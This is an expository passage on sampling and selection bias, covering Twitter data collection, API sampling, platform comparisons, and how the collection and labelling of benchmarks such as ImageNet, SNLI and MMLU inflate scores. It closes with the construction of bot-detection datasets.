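tagged tweets = tweets about the protests × share of them with a hashtag

As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 tweets a day discuss a protest and 80 per cent have the hashtag, a researcher who searches by hashtag will collect 8,000. If the number of tweets later grows to 50,000 a day but only 4 per cent have the hashtag, the researcher will collect 2,000. The dataset shrinks by three quarters while the conversation grows fivefold. Tufekci interviewed hundreds of protesters and observed their accounts over a long period but did not count the untagged tweets, so the evidence establishes the direction of the error better than its size.

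Tufekci says that all hashtag studies select on the dependent variable "by definition", which seems too strong. Tweets tagged #Bahrain are the right sample for studying how the hashtag's users argue with one another. The problem arises when researchers use a hashtag to represent a wider conversation or to study what makes a topic spread. Most large hashtag datasets come from hashtags that succeeded, so they contain few examples of topics that failed to spread.

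Researchers can find tweets that a hashtag search would miss. Freelon, Lynch and Aday collected every tweet that contained the word "Syria" in English or Arabic and only then looked at the hashtags. Researchers can also use a hashtag to find people and then collect everything those people write. Tufekci did something similar in August 2013, after a local authority near Gezi Park painted over a rainbow-coloured staircase. The protest hashtag trended briefly and vanished, but almost everyone in a group of people who had used it kept discussing the stairs without it.

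### The missing denominator

A count of clicks or retweets means little unless we know how many people could have clicked or retweeted. Five hundred retweets would be an extraordinary response from a thousand readers but a feeble one from ten million. Platforms publish these counts more readily than the size of the audience. Facebook's own researchers disclosed that about 35 per cent of a user's friends see a typical post, a figure outsiders could not have worked out from public data.

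The missing denominator weakens part of the report on the Arab uprisings. Aday and colleagues found that the shortened links drew more clicks from outside the region than from inside it. But Egypt had about 80 million people, roughly 1 per cent of the world's population. Suppose a link received 2,000 clicks in Egypt and 8,000 elsewhere. That would be 25 clicks per million people in Egypt and about one per million in the rest of the world. The right denominator is the number of Twitter users in each place, which would change these figures, but the same principle applies. The links may well have carried news abroad, as Aday and colleagues say, but we can't tell from the raw count that foreigners were more interested.

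The numerator can also mislead, because people retweet messages they dislike. Two influential studies took retweets as a measure of popularity or influence. In July 2012, "#Aurora" was trending because a gunman had killed people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. The fashion shop Celeb Boutique cheerfully tweeted that the cause was a dress of that name. Thousands of users retweeted the message in disgust, and a program that treated retweets as approval would have scored it as a success. In the terms introduced earlier, this is a conceptual gap, and collecting more retweets would not close it. Tufekci leaves open how common hostile retweets are.

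Automatic collection misses some exchanges on Twitter. Turkish users, for example, often discussed an opponent without naming the account, or posted a picture of a tweet instead of quoting it. Tufekci found more than 300 such pictures in one hour among 200 hand-picked accounts, but the group was too small and politically active to give a rate for Twitter as a whole. People also coordinated their posts to push a hashtag onto the list of trending topics, so the measurements partly reflected attempts to influence them.

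Social media researchers can also mistakenly credit a platform for the effects of outside events. Networks of Egyptian Twitter users changed greatly during January 2011, and researchers who model ideas as spreading like germs would look for the cause in messages passed from one user to the next. But the president of Tunisia had just fallen from power, and Egyptians could learn this from television or from a neighbour. Tufekci calls this a field effect, an event that reaches a whole society at once.

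### What Twitter data are good for

Tufekci does not conclude that researchers should have avoided Twitter. Shared datasets and tools let a community form around common problems, as in genetics, and let its members check one another's work. For some subjects, Twitter was arguably the only feasible source. Few social scientists could have surveyed Syrians about political divisions during the civil war, but they could read what Syrians wrote on Twitter.

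Whether Twitter is a suitable stand-in depends on the research question. Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2019), in *Social Data*, distinguish research about platforms from research that uses platforms to learn about something outside them. A study of how Twitter users share links needs no assumption about other people, but a study that uses tweets to estimate how common a disease is needs evidence that tweets track illness.

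A 2016 article by Grant Blank of the Oxford Internet Institute examined who used Twitter, and he explained the results to Sutcliffe (2017) in *Did you consider Twitter’s (lack of) representativeness before doing that predictive study?* British users were younger, wealthier and better educated than other internet users. American users were younger and wealthier than the rest of the population but not better educated. Tweets came from an even narrower group, since more than 40 per cent of account holders had never tweeted and the most active 15 per cent of users wrote 85 per cent of tweets.

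Blank concluded that Twitter was a good place to study how elites communicate, because elites were over-represented there. It could also help to forecast cinema takings, since cinema-goers resemble the people who tweet, but it was unsuitable for forecasting elections or estimating public opinion. Researchers can apply the same reasoning by comparing the people in their data with the people their claim is about. This only checks for sample bias, though, and cinema-goers might still talk about films differently on Twitter than they do among friends.

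### How good was the free data?

Most researchers who studied Twitter saw only part of it. They used a free service, the Streaming API, to request tweets by keyword, place or user. It supplied every matching tweet until the matches exceeded 1 per cent of all tweets at that moment. Beyond that limit, Twitter supplied a selection of the matches and did not disclose how it chose them. The complete feed, known as the Firehose, was very expensive.

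*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared tweets from Twitter's free service with those from the Firehose, which provides the full set. For four weeks from 14 December 2011, the researchers sent both services the same request for tweets about Syria. The free service returned 528,592 tweets and the Firehose 1,280,344. On an average day the free data contained 43.5 per cent of the full set, and the proportion fell when the number of tweets about Syria rose.

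An incomplete sample can still be a fair one. To find out whether this one was, Morstatter and colleagues ranked the hashtags in each dataset by frequency and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs of hashtags that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. The researchers then drew 100 random samples from the Firehose for each of five days, each as large as that day's free data.

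The random samples ranked the ten most common hashtags almost correctly. The free data did much worse, and on some days τ was negative. Over several hundred hashtags, the free data did about as well as the random samples. The errors at the top of the list were therefore due to how Twitter selected the tweets, not just to the smaller number of them. This is a problem for people who study hashtags, because they are usually interested in the most common ones.

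With one day of free data, researchers could identify on average 53 of the 100 users retweeted by the most people, and with all four weeks they could identify 73. The free data included 90 per cent of the tweets with a location attached, apparently because the request had specified a rectangle on the map. Outside the rectangle, the proportion was 39 per cent. These results come from one topic in one month, and other requests might have given better or worse coverage.

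*When is it Biased?* (2014) offered a partial remedy. Twitter also provided a small free stream of tweets on all subjects, and tests against the Firehose indicated that this stream was random. If a tenth of all tweets matched a researcher's request, filtering the random stream would yield an unbiased dataset equal to 0.1 per cent of Twitter, while the Streaming API would yield ten times as much, sometimes with a bias. The paper recommends keeping the larger dataset and using the random stream to detect periods when the larger one is unreliable.

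Twitter later gave academics an interface that could search its entire archive, and *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) found that the resulting datasets were almost complete. Eight years after Tufekci's paper, researchers could collect nearly every public tweet still on the platform about a given subject. This largely removed the errors that Twitter's selection of tweets had caused, but the mechanism bias remained because all the data still came from Twitter.

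### The end of free access

Geneticists can breed their own flies, but researchers who studied Twitter depended on the company for data. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, the company announced that it would charge for its data. A researcher writing in Fortune (2023) warned that large laboratories might manage to pay but many doctoral students would not. The company closed its academic programme and set the price of its enterprise service at $42,000 a month.

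Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data between 2006 and 2024, with 610,738 citations. The number of studies grew by a median of 25 per cent a year until 2023, then fell by 13 per cent after the company began to charge for access to its data. They expect a further decline, because much of the work from 2024 probably used tweets collected earlier. Some researchers could still pay for a cheaper plan, but according to an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review, it offers too few posts to support general conclusions, and researchers are wary of collecting posts by other means for fear that Musk would sue.

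The Digital Services Act may reopen some access for researchers in Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* lists X's failure to give researchers access to public data among the infringements. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Musk is trying to overturn the fine with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

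Research has since spread across more platforms. By Saha and Chandrasekharan's count, 15.6 per cent of contributions to ICWSM in 2026 mentioned Twitter or X, and 16.1 per cent mentioned Reddit. The price of data can't fully explain Twitter's decline, because its share was already below its peak in 2017–2021. Researchers had favoured blogs before Twitter. Between 2007 and 2011, 35.2 per cent of contributions mentioned blogs, but less than 1 per cent do now. No platform now holds the position that Twitter held in 2013, but the newest ones have attracted little work. Only three contributions in 2026 mentioned Bluesky, and three mentioned Mastodon, although both platforms drew users away from X.

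### Which findings hold on other platforms

The best test of a stand-in is to look for the same result elsewhere. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, tested two well-known claims this way. The first, that falsehood spreads farther than truth, came from a study of Twitter. The second, that conservative content attracts more engagement than liberal content, came from studies of Twitter and Facebook. They collected almost 11 million posts linking to news sites, mostly from January 2024, across seven platforms. The platforms ranged from Bluesky and Mastodon, where users shared mainly left-leaning news, to Gab and Truth Social on the right.

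The seven-platform study measured quality using ratings of news sites that combined the judgments of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. It compared posts by the same user, so that a popular account could not distort the result by preferring one kind of news. On all seven platforms, a user's links to low-quality sites attracted more likes and shares than the same user's links to high-quality sites. Across the platforms together, the difference between the lowest and highest quality was about 7 per cent. This supports the older claim about falsehood but doesn't exactly replicate it, because the Twitter study compared individual true and false stories rather than whole news sites.

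The conservative advantage did not hold across the seven platforms, where a news site's politics had no significant relationship with the engagement its links received. Instead, news did better on platforms that shared its political leaning (a correlation of 0.78, though from only seven points). Someone who studied a single platform would have measured a real effect, but could easily have mistaken its users' preferences for a property of social media.

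The wider comparison also helped to explain the result that held, the link between low-quality news sites and higher engagement. Ranking algorithms that promote these sites because they provoke reactions cannot be the whole cause, since the link was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in order of time. On X, the only platform that supplied view counts, the link between low quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the link between low quality and engagement, which suggests that extra exposure does not account for all of the extra likes and shares.

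Mosleh and colleagues could include only platforms that let outsiders collect individual users' posts. That ruled out Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, which have far more users than Gab or Mastodon. The availability of data, which made Twitter dominant in social media research, still determined which platforms they could compare.

An experiment provides more direct evidence that platforms differ. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 desktop social media users, who installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, five groups saw feeds altered in different ways to reduce hostility between political camps, for instance by moving constructive posts up, while a control group saw the usual feeds. On average, the changes reduced daily time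 on Facebook by 0.37 minutes and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes.

A company that had tried the changes only on X would have expected them to be good for business everywhere. But the effects are tiny, and because the extension altered all three feeds at once, users may have moved some of the extra time on X from the other two platforms. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether the platforms differ in their effect on political hostility, which fell slightly overall. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation, while one on X found a reduction. Those experiments changed different things about the feeds, so the platform may not explain the different results.

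Twitter has also changed over time. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, compared the news sites that attracted engagement on several platforms during the US elections of 2020 and 2024. They described each platform by a list of numbers, the share of its engagement that went to each of 79 sites, and compared two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

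Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The similarity score for two platforms is 1 when engagement is divided among sites in the same proportions on both, and 0 when the platforms have no sites in common. Comparing each platform in 2024 with itself in 2020 gave a score of 0.80 for YouTube, 0.72 for Reddit and 0.66 for Facebook, but only 0.48 for Twitter. Bluesky was the 2024 platform most similar to the Twitter of 2020, with a score of 0.61.

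Biologists keep standard strains in stock centres so that the flies they study change little from one decade to the next. Nobody preserved Twitter in this way, and many of its left-leaning users appear to have stopped using it. The comparison covers only engagement with political news, so other behaviour may have changed less. But a researcher who wants to apply a finding about political news on Twitter in 2020 has to justify applying it even to X, as the platform is now called.

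## How collecting and labelling examples changes the task

Researchers who collected tweets by hashtag got datasets that reflected when people used hashtags as well as what they discussed. The way researchers collect and label a benchmark's examples can also make it easier than the real-world task it stands in for, or change the ability it tests. Researchers have measured this effect for several well-known datasets.

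### How ImageNet's makers built it

The version of ImageNet that most researchers use as a benchmark comes from an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. It has 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million images for training and 150,000 for validation and testing. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains how its makers built it.

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and made sure that no category contained another. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions. Hardt and Recht count 118 dog breeds among the 1,000 categories. Each category has the same number of test images, so dogs determine almost 12 per cent of a program's score, whether or not the program's users photograph dogs.

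For each category, the makers searched Flickr and other sites for the name and its synonyms. Search engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, so the makers added related words ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Searching limited the dataset to online pictures that a search engine had matched to the right word. It also fixed the label before anyone looked at the picture, because an image found by searching for "whippet" could enter the dataset only as a whippet.

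The makers then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. About 49,000 people from 167 countries took part over several years. Each worker saw a grid of images with a definition of the category, and selected every image that contained the object, regardless of what else was in the picture. The workers were therefore only checking a name that somebody else had proposed, whereas a program taking the test has to name what is in an image.

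Several workers judged each image, and the makers kept it only if it won a "convincing majority" of the votes. They set how much agreement they required separately for each category, because people agree more readily about cats than about Burmese cats. The test therefore contains no images that the workers could not agree on, but a program that sorts people's holiday photographs will have to handle many.

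### How selection changes a score

A short formula describes what all this sifting does. Let x be a kind of case, P(x) its share of the task, and S = 1 the event that a case enters the dataset. By Bayes' rule, the share of x in the benchmark is

P(x | S=1) = P(S=1 | x) P(x) / P(S=1)

If a kind of case is more likely than average to be collected, it will be more common in the benchmark than in the task, while less likely kinds will be rarer.

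Suppose that 60 per cent of the cases in a task are easy and 40 per cent are hard. Collection keeps 90 per cent of the easy cases and 10 per cent of the hard ones, so it keeps 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 of all cases. Easy cases then make up 0.54 / 0.58 of the benchmark, or 93 per cent. If a system gets 95 per cent of easy cases and 50 per cent of hard cases right, the two accuracies are

benchmark: 0.93 × 95% + 0.07 × 50% ≈ 92%

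task: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 50% = 77%

Every label in this benchmark could be correct, and a larger benchmark collected in the same way would still give 92 per cent. The ranking of systems can change too. A second system that gets 90 per cent of easy cases and 70 per cent of hard ones right would score lower than the first on the benchmark, at 89 per cent, but do better on the task, at 82 per cent.

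Reweighting can correct this. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008) analyse a correction in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* that weights each case by P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x). They apply it to biased training data, but the arithmetic is the same for a test set. In the example, each easy case gets a weight of 0.58 / 0.9 = 0.64 and each hard case 0.58 / 0.1 = 5.8. Hard cases then count for 40 per cent of the total again, and the corrected score is 77 per cent.

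The correction makes the score less precise. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the roughly 69 hard cases would determine 40 per cent of the corrected score. The standard error of that score would be about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a random sample of the same size. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the errors can become excessively large when selection is strong.

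Someone also has to know the selection probabilities, which Cortes and colleagues suggest estimating from a large unlabelled sample of the whole task. If a kind of case appears 100 times in the full sample and 10 times in the selected part, its chance of selection is about 10 per cent. Benchmark makers could keep their rejected candidates for this purpose, but these would not include pictures that the search engine never returned.

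Reweighting fails when some kind of case has no chance of entering the benchmark, because calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. If collection in the example kept no hard cases, the system would score 95 per cent on the benchmark, and its accuracy on the task could be anything from 57 to 97 per cent. For medical data, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) states that every individual in the target population must have had a non-zero probability of selection. Astronomers who classify stars by their changing brightness have the same problem. According to *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011), their labelled data rarely cover all the kinds of object they want to classify. The paper recommends choosing additional objects to label, since weighting cannot supply the missing kinds.

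### Why ImageNet pictures look alike

We know the selection probabilities in the invented example, but not for ImageNet. To study their effect, Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, built a similar dataset in which nobody chose the pictures by looking at them.

Shirali and Hardt built a new dataset from LAION, a collection of 400 million images from the web with their captions. They selected an image if its caption contained the name of an ImageNet category and was close enough in meaning to the category's definition. This produced 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the new dataset than on ImageNet. Weighting the categories by how often they occurred in the new dataset lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

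Their explanation is that a caption gives little information about how a picture looks. Somebody who selects images by the caption "our dog at the beach" will get dogs in all sorts of poses and light, while a worker who can see the picture may prefer typical-looking dogs. If so, P(S=1 | x) in the formula depends on how typical the picture is. In almost two thirds of the categories, the images in the new dataset were significantly more varied than ImageNet's, and the models did worst in the categories where the difference was greatest.

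The comparison is imperfect. LAION's makers had used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to remove poorly matched pairs, so a picture's appearance affected its selection there too. Shirali and Hardt also relied mainly on CLIP to check that the new images were no harder to recognise. Its accuracy on the two datasets differed by only 2 per cent, but they concede that CLIP may have an advantage on images selected by their captions. Some of the drop may come from harder images or wrong labels rather than greater variety.

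### Confirming a label instead of naming the object

Once the pictures have been selected, the labels determine which answers count as right. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked new workers to label 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each category. They gathered about 14 possible labels per image by combining the official label with the top predictions of ten models. Some workers judged each label on its own, as in the original procedure. Others saw the most popular labels side by side, picked one for each object in the image, and identified the main object.

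When workers judged labels one at a time, they accepted far too many. For nearly 40 per cent of the images, they selected some other label at least as often as the official one. Even when they thought a picture showed a single object, they often accepted as many as ten labels. They selected substantially fewer when they had to choose between labels, so their confusion came partly from how the question was asked and not just from their lack of expertise. The original workers therefore could not have caught many of the search engine's mistakes. If a search for one breed of terrier returned a picture of another, they would probably have accepted it.

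More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these, most workers said the main object was not the one in the official label.

Giving each image a single label can make a model's score too low. Models were over 10 percentage points less accurate on images with several objects, but the gap almost vanished when Tsipras and colleagues accepted the name of any object in the image. The models had often correctly named an object other than the labelled one, which the benchmark counted as wrong.

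The labels can also make a score too high. When the official label did not name the main object, models still chose that label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tend to say that the main object is the military uniform, while models answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a pattern in the dataset, in which uniforms often appear in pictures labelled as helmets but not the other way round. Using this pattern raises scores on ImageNet but may not help elsewhere.

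In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues looked for the same effect in all 50,000 validation images. They kept the official label wherever a group of models all agreed with it, and had five workers assess the possible labels for each of the other 24,889 images. About 29 per cent of the relabelled images contained several objects or belonged to one of a pair of duplicate categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

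Beyer and colleagues then compared the models with an imaginary guesser that knows every correct label for an image and picks one at random. Pictures of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so the guesser would match the official label only 30 per cent of the time. Two of the best models matched the official label 71 per cent of the time. They conclude that the models exploit biases in the labelling. That doesn't quite follow, because a model that named the most prominent object could also beat a random guesser. The 650 images in the earlier study are better evidence for their conclusion, since people there thought an object other than the labelled one was more prominent.

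Models still show progress on ImageNet when the labels are better, but recent progress looks smaller. Among the weaker half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, an extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. Tsipras and colleagues also found that workers agreed more often with the answers of more accurate models. By 2020, they accepted the best models' answers almost as often as the official labels. These workers may miss some real improvement, because they can't be expected to tell apart ImageNet's 24 kinds of terrier.

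### When workers write the examples

ImageNet's workers labelled existing pictures, but in many language datasets from the same decade, workers wrote the examples themselves, so their habits could affect the test more.

SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, is a well-known case. Each worker read a premise, usually the caption of a photograph, and wrote three sentences called hypotheses, one definitely true given the premise, one possibly true and one definitely false. A system tested on SNLI is given a premise and one hypothesis and has to label which of the three relations holds. The workers therefore started with the label and wrote a sentence to fit it, whereas someone checking a claim against a news report has a claim that wasn't written to fit a label.

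*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. Nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which is right 34 per cent of the time. Instead, it was right 67 per cent of the time. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, it scored 54 and 52 per cent, against about 35 per cent for the most common label.

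To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated how strongly each word w was associated with each label c:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

The result is zero if the word is equally common under every label, and positive if it occurs more often than expected with label c. Words such as "nobody" and "never" indicated a false hypothesis, because negation is a quick way to contradict something. "Sleeping" did too, because it contradicts almost any activity, as did "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks belonged to the "possibly true" group. Workers often made a sentence uncertain by adding a reason or purpose, which made it longer.

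The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors." "Animal" and "outdoors" both turned out to be among the five strongest clues that a hypothesis was true.

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three of the best systems of the time on the items that the simple classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and on those it had got wrong. The strongest system got 93 per cent of the first group right, but only 73 per cent of the second. The artefacts therefore contributed a good deal to its overall score of 86.5 per cent. But they can hardly explain 73 per cent on items where they had misled the simple classifier, so the system must also have learned something about how the two sentences relate.

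Deleting the easy items from SNLI would not have fixed it. If a researcher removes every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two groups and becomes a clue that the hypothesis is not false. The dataset can be biased even if each example is correct, because the bias lies in how often certain words occur with each label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the artefacts across labels.

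A dataset can also reflect the habits of the individuals who wrote its examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One of these sets, OpenBookQA, had 5,457 science questions written by only 84 workers, one of whom wrote 24 per cent of them. When the researchers included the writer's identity in a model's input, its accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent. The model could also often identify the most productive writers from their questions alone.

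Geva and colleagues then tested the model on OpenBookQA questions by people whose work it had not seen in training. In five such tests, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of questions. The exact figures are uncertain, since the largest drop came from only about 44 questions, but accuracy was lower in all five tests. To check whether the unfamiliar writers had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved a small part of a productive writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's other questions quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not have happened if the questions had just been difficult.

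The effect was weak in MultiNLI, which had 380 writers and over 400,000 examples. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. This separation matters for any claim about real-world use, because a system's future users will not have written its training data.

### Questions and labels from language models

The systems in those experiments are long obsolete, but the problem remains. Researchers now often use language models to write questions and answers, and examples written this way have artefacts of their own.

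In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a modern version of the hypothesis-only test. They trained a small language model to pick the right answer to multiple-choice questions from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen in training.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the options | Accuracy by chance | Accuracy without the question |
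|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mostly writers of exams for people | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | As MMLU, with extra wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and language models | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Researchers | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro offers ten options instead of four to make guessing harder, but the trained model did slightly better with ten than with four. This is probably because people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote most of the wrong ones, so the trained model could pick out the right answer by its style. Chandak and colleagues also tested an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, and the trained model scored 61 per cent on it.

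Repairing such a benchmark is difficult. Other researchers had found that models could answer up to 70 per cent of the items in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without seeing the question. They published a corrected subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did worse when prompted without the question. But the model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93 per cent on the corrected set and 87 per cent on the original. The repair had removed the clues that ordinary models used but left others in place.

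These figures show how much information the options contain, not how much of it a model uses in a normal test. The same small model scored only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro without the question when the researchers had not trained it to answer from the options alone. Picking the right option without the question can also take relevant knowledge. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, give the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might use what it knows to work out that the question is probably about recycling, and answer that. Balepur and colleagues therefore count a shortcut only if models find the right answer but guess the wrong question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) also found that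 models that reason step by step often use more than simple cues when they see only the options.

Balepur and colleagues used language models to look for flaws in 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, and found the most flaws in questions written by crowd workers and by models. They also found that some of the answer options added in MMLU-Pro were implausible and others were correct. The added options lowered models' scores as intended, but marking a model wrong for choosing a second correct answer does not make the question harder. The audit's flaw counts are estimates, since the best automatic judges agreed with human annotators only about 80 per cent of the time.

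Chandak and colleagues propose to drop the options altogether. The model under test writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the correct one. They tried this on mathematics problems whose answers a program could verify, and measured agreement with the program by Scott's π:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is how often two graders agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, so π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The new method reached 0.97, and multiple choice only 0.26. Most of the grading errors in multiple choice occurred when a model picked the right option for a problem it could not solve unaided. Multiple choice had changed the task from producing an answer to recognising one. The two methods also ranked some models differently.

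The new method needs questions with a single specific answer. Questions like "Which of these is true?" make no sense without the options, so somebody has to rewrite or remove them. If the removed questions differ in difficulty from the rest, the formula for selection applies again.

Language models increasingly do the labelling too. *When the Text Is Silent* (November 2026) tested three models as annotators of texts about people. The models recognised nearly every public figure, but all three followed the text when it contradicted what they remembered. They made mistakes when the text lacked the relevant evidence and they filled the gap from memory. Among applicants with few documented qualifications, two of the models rated those with famous names higher for leadership, by 0.22 and 0.28 points. Hiding the names removed the effect, as did a reminder that different people can share a name,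 but both caused trade-offs when the models labelled gender.

Checking whether raters agree might not catch this kind of error. Two crowd workers seldom make the same careless mistake on the same item, but two of the three models shared a bias. Someone who compared only those two models would find that they agreed, and might conclude that the ratings were sound.

### When discarding disputed cases removes noise

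ImageNet's makers had a good reason to discard disputed images, because some workers make mistakes or ignore the instructions, and voting helps correct for this. If each worker judges an image correctly 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time. When the makers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five wrong labels.

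That check covered only images that had passed the vote, so it missed any good images rejected in the vote. It also tested only whether the labelled object was in the picture, so an image of a soldier in a pickelhaube would count as correctly labelled "pickelhaube" even if most people would call it a picture of a uniform.

The calculation for five workers also assumes that all images are equally difficult, which they are not. Suppose that every candidate shows the object, that workers recognise it 95 per cent of the time in easy images and 60 per cent of the time in hard ones, and that an image needs four votes out of five to be included. The vote will keep 98 per cent of the easy images and 34 per cent of the hard ones. If hard images make up 40 per cent of the candidates, they will make up only 19 per cent of the benchmark. The system from the earlier example, with a true accuracy of 77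 per cent, would score about 87 per cent, ten points higher, even though the vote removed no wrong labels.

Evidence suggests that voting affected ImageNet in a similar way. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers accepted each of their new ImageNet images, and made three versions of the new test set, with average acceptance rates of 73, 85 and 93 per cent. Shirali and Hardt found that stricter agreement produced images that looked more alike. The strictest version was the most similar to the original ImageNet, and the loosest was the closest to the images they had selected by caption.

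Tsipras and colleagues found that models could still do poorly on images that nearly all workers had accepted, so a less varied set of images is not necessarily an easier one. How much a strict vote inflates a score depends on how often the images that are hard for people are also hard for models.

Whether it is justified to discard examples that people labelled differently depends on why they disagreed. If some of them were careless, more votes will settle the label and nothing is lost. If the item itself is defective, it should be removed. For example, a question with two correct answers, only one of which earns a point, is a flaw in the test and not a hard part of the task. When Balepur and colleagues removed badly written questions from benchmarks, the ranking of models changed more than it would have by chance.

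When people disagree about a label because they lack knowledge, it is better to ask an expert than to take a vote. A vote among non-experts would tend to remove the dogs that are hardest to identify, although ImageNet's makers had added the breeds to test fine distinctions. Hardt and Recht report that researchers who later re-examined ImageNet's dogs had to consult experts from the American Kennel Club.

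Some images remain ambiguous even to experts, and a test with one right answer per image can't score them fairly. Users will still submit such images, so a benchmark's makers should at least say how many they left out. Beyer and colleagues reported that their improved labels cover 46,837 of the 50,000 validation images. They discarded the other 3,163 because no proposed label had enough support from the workers. Their best combination of models was right on 91.2 per cent of the remaining images, but its accuracy on the discarded 6 per cent is unknown.

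## High scores in Twitter bot detection and how the data were gathered

A Twitter bot is an account that a program runs wholly or partly. Checking whether an account is a bot is much harder than checking an ImageNet label, which anyone can do by looking at the picture. Yet researchers have built detectors that separate bots from human accounts almost perfectly on benchmark datasets. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, traced these scores to how other researchers had gathered and labelled the accounts.

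### Why it is hard to know which accounts are bots

Bots inflate follower counts, advertise products and spread political messages. Estimates of how many bots there are differ widely. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company estimated that bots made up less than 5 per cent of its monetisable users, and Musk said there were many more. Platforms keep their detection methods secret, so journalists and academics rely on public tools. One of the most widely used is Botometer, which scores an account using more than 1,000 features of its profile, posts and contacts.

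Building a bot detector requires accounts that somebody has already labelled, and the labels are open to doubt. Operators try to make their bots look human. People who judge accounts by eye often agree with one another, but they can make the same mistakes. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to think an account is a bot when they disagree with its opinions. Researchers also define bots differently. If a program writes an account's posts and a person answers the replies, some call the account a bot and others call it human.

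### How researchers found bots and people

Dataset makers have often inferred whether an account was a bot or a human from where they found it. Some bought fake followers from online markets. Others set up bait accounts, called honeypots, and collected the spammers who came to them. For a dataset about the 2018 US elections, researchers gathered accounts that had used hashtags such as #2018midterms. Human accounts came from other sources, including celebrity lists and people who had passed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

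For *TwiBot-20*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021) wanted a more varied selection of accounts. They started from accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, then added their followers and the accounts they followed, up to three steps away. Five paid annotators judged each account, and a label needed four votes. The researchers sent questions to some of the remaining accounts, examined others themselves and discarded those they could not agree on. They counted every verified account as human. In 2020, Twitter gave its verified badge mainly to public figures and organisations.

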